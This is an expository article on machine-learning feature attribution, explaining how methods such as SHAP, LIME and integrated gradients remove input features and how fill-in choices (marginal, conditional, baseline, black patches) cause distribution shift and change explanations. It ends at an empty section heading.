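# Feature attribution when removing input features causes distribution shift

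## What removing a feature from a model's input means

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each feature of the input contributed to it. The model is usually a classifier, which takes an input such as a photograph, a sentence or a row of a table and returns a probability for each of several classes. A feature is one part of that input, such as a pixel, an image patch, a word or a column. For photographs, people usually display the scores as a heatmap.

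Developers use the scores to find out, for instance, whether an animal classifier relies on the background. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a legal use. A US lender who refuses credit must send the applicant the principal reasons, and researchers have proposed attribution methods for writing these notices when a black-box model made the decision. Such a notice is useful only if the listed reasons are the ones the model used, a property researchers call fidelity, or faithfulness.

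Many attribution methods score features by removing them and measuring how the prediction changes, and most tests of fidelity do the same. But most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so removing a feature means replacing its value with another. The change in the prediction then depends on the replacement value as well as on the loss of the original.

### The main attribution methods

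The input gradient is the derivative of the class score with respect to each feature, or how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. It takes little compute, but Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, point out that it shows which changes would make an image more or less car-like, whereas people ask which parts of the image support the label "car". It also fails wherever the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no attribution even though the output depends only on $x$.

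Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The baseline represents an input with every feature absent, and for images it is typically all black. In the example above, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so $x$ correctly scores $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$. In general the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that this is the only method that satisfies their axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they prove four replacements.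 These results don't determine which baseline to use, and the choice can change the scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. Each feature scores ½ with baseline $(0,0)$, but the scores are 0 and 1 with baseline $(1,0)$.

Occlusion covers one feature at a time and records how far the output falls. If the model computes $x_1x_2$ and its output is 1, replacing either feature with zero reduces the output to zero. Both features therefore score 1, and the scores sum to twice the output. The opposite error occurs when two features carry the same evidence, because covering either one leaves the output unchanged and both score zero.

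LIME makes many copies of the input, each with a random group of features removed, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output based on which features were present, and uses its coefficients as the scores. For images, the features are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and LIME typically removes a patch by turning it grey.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. Feature $i$ then scores

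$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The weight is the probability that, in a random ordering of the features, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in output from adding $i$ when features are added one at a time in random order. For $x_1x_2$, with zeros for absent features, adding the first feature changes nothing and adding the second raises the output by 1, so each gets ½. The exact sum runs over every subset, which Sarpong and Commey consider practical only up to about 20 features. Kernel SHAP, a common implementation, estimates the values from a sample of subsets with a weighted regression much like LIME's. The formula takes $v(S)$ as given and does not specify how to run a model on only the features in $S$.

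### One framework for 26 methods

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 methods, occlusion, LIME and SHAP among them, differ in only three choices: how they remove features, which output of the model they examine, and how they summarise each feature's influence. Some examples:

| Method | What replaces a removed feature | Output examined | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
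| Occlusion | Zero | One prediction | Fall when a single feature goes |
| LIME (images) | A default such as grey | One prediction | Coefficients of a linear model |
| Meaningful Perturbations | A blurred copy | One prediction | Small set whose removal lowers the output |
| Kernel SHAP | Values from other examples | One prediction | Shapley value |
| LossSHAP | Values likely given the kept features | Error on one prediction | Shapley value |
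| Permutation test | Values from other examples | Error over a whole dataset | Rise in error when a single feature goes |

Any choice in one column can be combined with any choice in the others. Covert and colleagues ran 80 combinations, 68 of them new. Integrated gradients is not one of the 26 methods because it integrates gradients along a path instead of removing groups of features, but its baseline raises the same difficulty.

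A model is a function of a fixed list of inputs, and a typical image network has no way to represent a missing pixel. A black pixel has the value zero, the same value it would have on a black dog. Deleting a word from a sentence gives the model a different sentence, often an ungrammatical one. A removal-based method therefore needs a second function that accepts any subset of the features and whose output does not depend on the values of the rest. Covert and colleagues call this a subset function, and nearly every method builds it by running the original model on a modified input. One can instead train a separate model for each subset, which for 12 features means 4,096 models, or train a single model on inputs with gaps so that it learns to treat the filler as "missing". With decision trees, the method can follow both branches at a split on a removed feature and average the results.

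The common fill-ins are:

- a constant, such as zero, black, grey or the feature's mean;
- a blurred copy of the region, which keeps large shapes (a blurred mountain is still a mountain) and so removes only part of the information;
- random noise, for example values drawn uniformly from the feature's range;
- values from other examples in the dataset, drawn without regard to the kept features (marginal fill-in);
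- values that are plausible given the kept features (conditional fill-in), for example from a generative model that paints in the missing region.

### Lost information and unfamiliar inputs

Consider an invented example. A classifier looks at a photograph of a dog on a lawn and returns "dog" with 90% confidence. Someone covers a patch of grass with a black square, and confidence falls to 40%. An occlusion heatmap would mark that patch as a major reason for the prediction. Now the same person paints different grass into the patch instead of the square, and confidence is 89%. The fall of 50 points splits into two parts:

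$$0.90 - 0.40 = \underbrace{(0.90 - 0.89)}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{(0.89 - 0.40)}_{\text{effect of the fill-in}}$$

Losing the information in that particular grass accounts for one point of the drop. The black square caused the other 49, presumably because few training photographs showed dogs beside black squares. A difference between the inputs a model trained on and the inputs it now receives is called a distribution shift, and inputs far from the training data are called out-of-distribution. When a fill-in systematically skews predictions, researchers call this missingness bias.

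The accuracy of the split depends on the repainting. One repainted patch is one sample, and a careful calculation would average over many plausible ones. The single point measures the information this patch gave the model beyond what the rest of the picture already provided. It doesn't show that grass in general is irrelevant to this model, because the repainted photograph is still full of grass.

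As early as 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that a score may drop after removal simply because the altered image is unlike anything in the network's training data. They could not find an empirical test that separated artifacts of the removal from a bad model or a bad attribution, so they turned to axioms. Choosing a better constant does not obviously help. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared the fixed fill-ins in common use and found that the more thoroughly a fill-in removed information, the further out of distribution it pushed the image.

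### How researchers test attributions

The standard tests remove features too. Samek and colleagues set the pattern in 2015: rank the regions of an image by their scores, destroy them one after another with the most relevant first, and watch the class score. They replaced 9×9-pixel squares with uniform noise, 100 squares per image, and measured the area over the resulting curve,

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Bigl\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Bigr\rangle$$

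where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $L$ the number of removals, and the brackets an average over images. A good ranking makes the score collapse early, so a larger area is better. One can also remove the least relevant features first, in which case a good ranking keeps the score up for as long as possible.

Samek and colleagues used a random ranking as a control. Gradient heatmaps did worse than this control on one set of scene photographs, but started out clearly better on photographs from the collection used to train the same classifier. They attributed the first result to images that lay outside the training data, which would mean that distribution shift was affecting the comparison before any pixels were removed.

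Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned the idea into two tests, now called deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the most important, and plots the class probability. A smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion adds the pixels to a canvas in the same order, and a larger area is better. They recognised that the canvas can mislead the classifier. If the first region to appear on a plain canvas happens to be oval, for example, the model may classify it as a balloon. They therefore used a blurred canvas for insertion, but kept a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can infer a small blurred region from its surroundings. Each choice is reasonable, but as a result the two tests give the model different kinds of unrealistic image. *Back to the Baseline* estimated that about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution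 images, while most of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data.

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures on a rationale $r$, the set of words that an explanation selects. With $m(\cdot)_j$ for the probability of the predicted class,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

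Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's probability for its predicted class falls after removing the selected words, and sufficiency measures how much it falls after keeping only those words. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. In 2019 results on movie reviews, LIME scored 0.187 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.058 for random scores, and 0.093 on sufficiency, compared with 0.330. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still applies both measures to LIME and Kernel SHAP explanations of language models.

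Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. In an invented example, a sentiment model gives "not boring, superb" a 90% chance of being positive. One explanation picks "superb" and another picks "not". For sufficiency, only the picked word is kept, and a smaller fall in the prediction is better. If the model gives "superb" alone 90% and "not" alone 50%, the falls are 0 and 40 points, so sufficiency favours "superb". For comprehensiveness, the picked word is removed, and a larger fall is better. If the model gives "not boring" 80% and "boring, superb" 50%, removing "superb" causes a fall of 10 points and removing "not" a fall of 40, so comprehensiveness favours "not".

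The tests must also fill in the features they remove, and the choice of fill-in can change which attribution method scores best. In 2020 Covert and colleagues scored Shapley explanations of a handwritten-digit classifier with a deletion test that tracked the model's error, so higher scores were better. When the test replaced pixels with zeros, explanations built with zeros scored 10.3, and explanations built with a surrogate model (a second network trained to imitate the first on inputs with gaps) scored 4.4. For a digit whose curves they plotted, the order reversed when the test used the surrogate to handle removal. Some researchers now choose a removal test for its fill-in. *H-Sets* (2026), a study of feature interactions in image classifiers, rejects deletion and insertion because they introduce artifacts and distribution shift, and rejects retraining the model after removal because it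 takes too much computation. Its own test still removes the most important pixels step by step, but fills the gaps with noisy estimated values meant to keep the images closer to the training data.

### What the user wants to know

People disagree about fill-ins partly because they are asking different questions. Someone who asks which features mattered may want to know what the model computes on any input, realistic or not. The fall to 40% in the dog example is then a correct answer, and a useful one if users will upload photographs with black bars across them. Others may want to know what the model uses on realistic inputs, in which case the effect of that patch is about one percentage point. Others may want to know which features in the data predict the label. If dogs stand on lawns more often than cats do, grass predicts "dog" even if this classifier ignores it.

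In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right kind of Shapley value depends on whether the question is about the model or the data. To illustrate the first case, they used a model of loan defaults. They set each applicant's highest-scoring features to their average values, one by one, and measured how fast the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster when they used scores that ignored the correlations between features. Scores that followed the correlations gave credit to correlated features that the model barely used, so changing those features had little effect. For the second case, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes to determine a simulated drug response, trained a model, and ranked the genes. The scores that followed the correlations recovered more of the 40.

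Neither ignoring nor respecting the correlations between features exactly measures what the model uses on realistic inputs. Ignoring them produces inputs that could never occur, and respecting them can give credit to a feature the model never uses.

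## Two correlated features: Shapley values under different fill-ins

An example with two features is small enough to show every step at which marginal and conditional fill-in part ways. Suppose both features are binary and always equal, so that half of all inputs are $(0,0)$ and the other half are $(1,1)$. The model is

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 10\,x_1(1-x_2)$$

On real data the second term is always zero, because either $x_1=0$ or $x_2=1$. The model returns 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at $(1,1)$, as the simpler model $f=x_1$ would. The two models differ only at $(1,0)$, an input that never occurs, where the longer formula gives 11.

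### Every value in the calculation

Explaining the output of 1 at $(1,1)$ with Shapley values requires the model's output $v(S)$ for each subset $S$ of kept features. Suppose the method keeps only $x_1=1$. Marginal fill-in draws $x_2$ from the dataset without regard to $x_1$, so $x_2$ is 0 half the time and the average output is $(11+1)/2=6$. Conditional fill-in draws $x_2$ only from inputs where $x_1=1$, so $x_2$ is always 1 and the output is 1.

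| Features kept | Marginal fill-in | Conditional fill-in |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(0+1)/2 = 0.5$ | $(0+1)/2 = 0.5$ |
| $x_1$ only | $(11+1)/2 = 6$ | $1$ |
| $x_2$ only | $(0+1)/2 = 0.5$ | $1$ |
| Both | $1$ | $1$ |

With two features there are two orders in which to add them, and each score is the average contribution over both. Marginal fill-in gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[(6-0.5)+(1-0.5)] = 3.0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12[(0.5-0.5)+(1-6)] = -2.5$$

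and conditional fill-in gives

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac12[(1-0.5)+(1-1)] = 0.25$$

Both pairs of scores add up to 0.5, the gap between this prediction and the average one, so checking the sum would not reveal a problem. The marginal scores suggest that $x_1$ pushes the prediction strongly up and $x_2$ pushes it strongly down, but both effects come from the model's output of 11 at $(1,0)$. For the simpler model $f=x_1$, the marginal scores would be 0.5 and 0, while the conditional scores would still be 0.25 each because the two models agree wherever there is data.

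"Marginal" fill-ins can be drawn in more than one way. The table draws the removed features together from one row of the dataset. One could instead draw each feature separately from its own column, which also breaks the link between the removed features. With no features kept, the average then covers all four combinations and is 3 instead of 0.5, and the scores become 1.75 and −3.75. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the same pair of always-equal features to show that the two procedures give different results.

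### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Conditional fill-in looks better so far, but it has an awkward property of its own. Take the linear model $f=x_1$, and let both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. At $(1,1)$ marginal fill-in gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, which matches the formula. Under conditional fill-in, keeping only $x_2=1$ makes the expected value of $x_1$ equal to 0.8, so

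$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[(1-0)+(1-0.8)] = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12[(0.8-0)+(1-1)] = 0.4$$

The model never reads $x_2$, yet $x_2$ gets 40% of the credit, because knowing it helps one guess $x_1$.

In 2020 Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health-survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. Conditional scores still gave body mass index credit, and including it among the scored features shrank the scores of the other four. So a conditional explanation depends partly on which unused columns the analyst includes. Chen and colleagues suggested that if a developer has excluded a sensitive attribute but other columns stand in for it, conditional scores can reveal this, though they acknowledged that a plain correlation analysis can too.

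### The case for marginal fill-in

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider credit for an unused feature a plain mistake, and trace it to a confusion between observing a value and setting it. They separate the features of an object in the world from the numbers someone types into the model. In the world, features may cause one another or share a common cause. Inside the computer the only causal relation is that the inputs determine the output. To find out what an input does, one sets it to a value and leaves the other inputs distributed as before. In Judea Pearl's notation for causal interventions, with $T$ for the kept features and $\bar T$ for the removed ones, this is

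$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})]$$

The right-hand side is marginal fill-in. The argument doesn't require knowing how the real-world features affect one another. The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined its values with conditional fill-in, and used marginal fill-in only as an approximation that is easier to compute. The argument led Janzing and colleagues to conclude that marginal fill-in was the right definition, and that researchers working on better estimates of the conditional version were making the SHAP software worse.

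Their experiments add little to the argument. They compared both kinds of score with $\alpha_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$, the contribution of feature $j$ in a linear model with coefficients $\alpha_j$, and the marginal scores were closer. But that expression is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the result was almost guaranteed. The loan test of Chen and colleagues has a similar weakness. Setting an applicant's feature to its average changes the log odds of a logistic model by exactly the size of the marginal score, so ranking by marginal scores was bound to lower the predicted risk fastest.

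Sundararajan and Najmi reached a similar position through axioms. One axiom, Dummy, requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the model's output. Shapley values satisfy it with respect to $v$, not $f$. Conditional fill-in builds the correlations in the data into $v$, so a feature can affect $v$ without affecting $f$.

Their second example concerns the direction of an effect. Let $f = 100x + y$, and let the inputs $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ be equally likely. Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 at $x=1$ raises the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional score of $y$ falls from about 16.1 to −7.9. The value $y=0$ occurs only with $x=1$, which adds 100 to the output, so $y=0$ gets some of the credit for $x$. A reader comparing the two scores could easily conclude that increasing $y$ lowers the model's output.

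Sundararajan and Najmi's own proposal, Baseline Shapley, replaces removed features with their values in one fixed input $x'$, so that $v(S)=f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$. They prove that, under minor technical conditions, it is the only method that satisfies Dummy and four further axioms. The baseline can be chosen to keep features that a person can't change out of the explanation. If it has the same age as a rejected loan applicant, for example, age gets a score of zero. But the method can still evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs. In the opening example, a baseline of $(0,0)$ gives scores of 6 and −5, which are more extreme than the 3.0 and −2.5 from marginal fill-in. A baseline of $(1,1)$ gives 0 and 0, and the marginal scores are the average of the two baselines' scores.

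### The case for staying close to the data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, made the most detailed case against marginal fill-in. The data manifold is the region of feature space where real inputs lie. In the opening example, it is two of the four points. Marginal fill-in combines parts of different inputs, and the result usually lies off the manifold, where training did not constrain the model's output. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal scores are not a controlled study of the model's formula either, because they depend so much on how the model happens to behave on inputs it wasn't trained for.

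They tested this with outlier detection. Each of 10,000 synthetic inputs had 20 features. In a normal input, all 20 were near 0 or all were near 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were near one of these values and the rest were near the other. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, classified every input correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should therefore give the five highest scores to the first five features. Marginal explanations failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when the noise was smallest, and for two-thirds when it was largest. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

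This happens because splicing a normal input near 0 with one near 1 produces an outlier, which the detector flags. The task therefore favours conditional fill-in, since the model is meant to detect mismatched features. A model that ignores such mismatches would be less affected by the splicing.

In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from 1994 US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned a copy to depend less on the sex entry. The copy made the same prediction for 98.5% of people and was equally accurate, but its marginal score for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero. The two networks had similar conditional scores. The zero is correct under Janzing and colleagues' definition, because changing the sex entry alone no longer affects the output. But it would mislead someone checking whether men and women get different predictions,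 because the other columns carry much of the same information. Marginal scores can be misleading when a model behaves differently on unrealistic inputs than on real ones.

Averaged scores can also go wrong. When the probability of the true class is being explained, each feature's average score over the dataset should be its share of the model's accuracy. Frye and colleagues computed these shares for a network that predicts the age of abalone, a shellfish, from eight closely correlated features, mostly lengths and weights. Marginal fill-in gave one feature a large negative share, as if the network would do better without it, while conditional fill-in gave every feature a positive share.

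Covert and colleagues argue more formally that conditional fill-in is the only way of removing features that agrees with the standard axioms of probability. The opening example shows how marginal fill-in violates them. A prediction made without knowing $x_1$ should equal the average of the predictions made once $x_1$ is known. Under marginal fill-in, those predictions are 6 for $x_1=1$ and 0 for $x_1=0$, which average 3, but the prediction with nothing known is 0.5. Under conditional fill-in they are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. This matters if $v(S)$ is supposed to be a prediction from partial information. Janzing and colleagues would reply that $v(S)$ should be the result of an intervention, in which case the axiom doesn't apply.

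### Different questions, and a third answer

Frye and colleagues prove that if a model's predicted probabilities are exactly right, so that $f_y(x)=p(y\mid x)$, then $v(S)$ under conditional fill-in equals $p(y\mid x_S)$, the probability of the label given the kept features. The scores then describe how well each feature predicts the label in the data, and they are the same for every such model. They checked this on a survey of drug use, with ten yes-or-no answers as features and LSD use as the label. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional scores of a single forest trained on all ten features.

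Chen and colleagues found a faster way to answer questions about the data. In their leukaemia experiment, the original model, a lasso, tended to use one gene from each correlated group and leave out the others. They also fitted an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Its marginal scores recovered the relevant genes about as well as the lasso's conditional scores did. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

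*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, that if changing one feature in the world would change another, the explanation should count that indirect effect. In the linear example with correlation 0.8, suppose $x_2$ causes $x_1$. Setting $x_2$ to 1 then raises the expected value of $x_1$ to 0.8, and the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, as with conditional fill-in. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or a hidden third factor causes both, setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, and the scores are 1 and 0, as with marginal fill-in. The correlation is the same in all three cases, so the user cannot tell from the data alone which scores are right and has to supply the causal structure. The field has not converged on one definition, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still presents both the marginal and conditional versions.

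### How to estimate conditional values

Marginal fill-in needs only a sample of rows from the dataset, while conditional fill-in needs the distribution of the removed features given the kept ones, for every subset of kept features. Nobody knows these distributions for real data.

The simplest estimate uses the rows that match the kept values. It worked for the ten yes-or-no answers in the drug survey, but it fails for measurements that rarely repeat. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in the input is unique in the dataset, every feature gets the same score, whatever the model computes. Keeping any one feature leaves only one matching row, the input itself, so the first feature in the order gets the whole difference between the input's prediction and the average prediction, and the rest get nothing. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature an equal share. The estimate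 can also include nearby rows, but on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients the scores depended on how close a row had to be.

If the data follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, there is an exact formula for the expected values of the removed features:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}\mid x_S] = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S)$$

This is where the 0.8 in the linear example came from. For less regular data, Frye and colleagues proposed two learned estimates. One is a generative model that proposes values for the removed features given the kept ones. The other is a surrogate, trained on randomly masked inputs to match the original model's output on the complete input. They measured the mean squared error between that output and each estimate of $v(S)$:

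| Dataset | Marginal fill-in | Generative model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

No method can reach zero error, because the kept features do not fully determine the output. For the drug survey, the best possible error was 0.0436, so the surrogate came very close. It also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative model. But each new model needs its own surrogate, whereas one generative model works for every model trained on the same data. A low average error does not guarantee that a particular explanation is accurate.

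### Why random-mask training works

A surrogate imitates an existing model. One can also train a classifier on masked inputs with the true labels, and a short proof shows that it then outputs the distribution of the label given any subset of features.

Draw an input $X$ with label $Y$ from the data, and draw the set $S$ of kept features at random, independently of both, giving every subset some chance. The classifier receives the kept values $X_S$ and the mask, and returns probabilities $q(y\mid x_S,S)$. Log loss charges it $-\log q$ for the true label. Because the mask carries no information about the input or the label, the label still has distribution $p(y\mid x_S)$ once $S$ and $x_S$ are known. The expected loss for that subset and those values is therefore

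$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x_S)\log q(y\mid x_S,S) = \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y\mid x_S)\log p(y\mid x_S)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p(y\mid x_S)\log\frac{p(y\mid x_S)}{q(y\mid x_S,S)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The entropy does not depend on the classifier. The KL divergence is never negative, because the logarithm is concave and Jensen's inequality gives

$$\sum_y p\log\frac{q}{p} \le \log\sum_y p\,\frac{q}{p} \le \log 1 = 0$$

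with equality only when $q=p$. The total loss averages these terms over all subsets and inputs, so a classifier minimises it exactly when $q(y\mid x_S,S)=p(y\mid x_S)$ for every subset and almost every input. $\blacksquare$

Suppose 80% of the photographs that share a certain visible patch show dogs. For these photographs, predicting "dog" with probability 0.8 gives an average log loss of 0.500 (using natural logarithms). Predicting 0.9 gives 0.545, and predicting 0.5 gives 0.693.

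The same proof covers surrogates. Drawing the label from the original model's probabilities $f_y(X)$, instead of using the true label, makes the optimum $\mathbb{E}[f_y(X)\mid x_S]$, which is the conditional value $v(S)$. Squared error has the same optimum, and Frye and colleagues used that version.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a classifier flexible enough to represent all of these distributions. In practice, a network may do poorly on subsets that were rare in training. The proof also requires the mask to be independent of the input. If the mask depends on the input, the label's distribution given the kept values and the mask is no longer $p(y\mid x_S)$, because the choice of mask may itself reveal the label. Random masks prevent this during training, which is why EVAL-X, a model for scoring explanations, was trained on them.

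### Small changes to the input or the model

In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) studied how much the scores can change when the input or the model changes slightly. They found that one fill-in is more robust to changes in the input and the other to changes in the model.

For changes to the input, suppose the model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs, and never exceeds $B$ in size. For $d$ features, the Shapley values at $x$ and $x'$ then satisfy

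$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f,x')\|_2 \le 2\sqrt d\; g\,\|x-x'\|_2, \qquad g = \begin{cases} L & \text{baseline or marginal}\\ L+2BM & \text{conditional}\end{cases}$$

The extra term arises because changing the kept features also changes the distribution from which conditional fill-in draws the removed ones. $M$ limits how quickly that distribution can change, and it is zero when the features are independent. For two standard normal features with correlation 0.8, Lin and colleagues' formula gives $M \approx 1.05$, so for a classifier with $B=1$ the constant rises from $L$ to about $L+2.1$. The bound goes to infinity as the correlation approaches 1, but in their simulations with perfectly correlated features, conditional scores changed by a finite amount, though more than marginal scores did.

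For changes to the model, the bound is

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\|_2 \le 2\sqrt d\;\|f-f'\|_\infty$$

where the last factor is the largest difference between the two models' outputs. For baseline and marginal fill-in it covers all possible inputs, and for conditional fill-in only those that can occur in the data. In the opening example, $f$ and the simpler model $x_1$ never differ on real data, so their conditional scores have to be identical. Over all four inputs they differ by up to 10, and the bound allows the marginal scores to move by 28. They actually move by about 3.5, from $(0.5, 0)$ to $(3.0,-2.5)$. Lin and colleagues ran a similar test with two logistic models whose coefficients were $[5,0,3,1]$ and $[0,5,3,1]$, on data where the first two features were equal. The conditional scores of the two models were almost the same, while the baseline and marginal scores could differ widely.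 The gap narrowed as they weakened the correlation.

These are worst-case bounds, which Lin and colleagues say are often overly conservative. The main results also assume exact conditional values, so they don't account for the error in learned estimates of those values. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower $L$, made the scores steadier under small input changes. This held for all three fill-ins on a wine-quality dataset and for baseline fill-in on three image datasets.

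### Using only unmodified data

In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Li and Ting (2025) propose avoiding fill-ins altogether. They define an attribution as valid only if the method computes it from an unmodified dataset, which rules out LIME and the usual implementations of SHAP. Retraining a classifier for every subset of features would meet this definition but would take far too much computation.

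Their method, DFAX, takes the classifier's predictions for a dataset and looks at one feature at a time. It estimates how common the input's value of that feature is among examples that the classifier puts in the same class, and subtracts how common it is among all the others:

$$I(x^*,s) = p^s(x^* \mid \text{same predicted class}) - p^s(x^* \mid \text{other classes})$$

On ten datasets of tables, text and images, DFAX had an average deletion score of 0.324, where lower is better, compared with 0.525 for SHAP and 0.571 for a random ranking. Its average insertion score, where higher is better, was 0.771. SHAP scored 0.546, below the random ranking's 0.584. DFAX was also the fastest method on all three datasets where Li and Ting compared running times.

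The drawback is that DFAX never runs the classifier on new inputs, so two classifiers that assign the same classes to the dataset get the same explanation, however differently they work. In the opening example, with outputs of 0 and 1 as the two classes, both features score 1 whether the classifier reads $x_1$, $x_2$ or both. Li and Ting note that one can even replace the predictions with the true labels, and the scores then describe the data without reference to any classifier.

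Looking at one feature at a time also misses interactions. Suppose two independent binary features are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the class is 1 exactly when they differ. Each value is then equally common in both classes, so both features score zero even though together they determine the class. Shapley values would divide the credit between them. DFAX scores also don't have to add up to a particular total, and Li and Ting leave the study of DFAX's axioms to future work.

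The deletion and insertion results also need some caution, because Li and Ting computed them by replacing features with random draws from a normal distribution, which produces the kind of input their definition forbids. They argue that the definition restricts only how a method builds an explanation, not how researchers test it. But the classifier's output on those inputs is no more reliable in a test than in an explanation, so the scores don't show how well DFAX identifies what the classifier uses on realistic data.

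## Blacked-out image patches: how masks bias image classifiers and how the bias is corrected

Black is an especially popular fill-in for images, on the theory that values near zero are neutral. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how black fill-ins affect a classifier. They divided each image from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. They then removed more and more patches and tracked the predictions of two models of similar size. For a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the patches black. For a ViT-S, a small vision transformer, they dropped the patches from the input, since a transformer can run without them. They trained both models with random crops and flips only, so the training images contained no artificial squares.

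As more patches were blacked out, the ResNet increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black, while the ViT classified it as a flatworm or a sea slug. Lost information alone should produce many different mistakes, but the ResNet kept making the same few. These mistakes also match how the masked images look, since black squares scattered over a grid resemble a crossword.

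Jain and colleagues then looked at how individual predictions changed as they blacked out patches, starting with the least relevant. If the black squares only hid information, most predictions should have stayed the same for a while. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even in this order, while the ViT's mostly stayed the same. The order only roughly reflected relevance because it came from a saliency map of a standard ResNet-50, but it was the same for both models.

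A changed prediction can still be sensible, as with the sea slug. The test for this used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, so that two breeds of dog are close together and a dog and a crossword are far apart. It measured how close each changed prediction was to the original one. By the time a quarter of the image had been removed, the ResNet's new predictions were largely irrelevant to the image, while the ViT's stayed related to its original ones.

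Other solid colours and random noise gave much the same results as black. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise images blurred all over. Three other kinds of convolutional network also showed the bias, as did a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes to its input. The bias was weaker when the patches were very large.

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) had found a similar gap in accuracy. With half the image content removed, a ResNet-50 had 0.1% accuracy, while DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, had 70%. Part of the gap comes from the heavy data augmentation used to train DeiT models, which makes them more robust than plain vision transformers.

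### LIME explanations in eight colours

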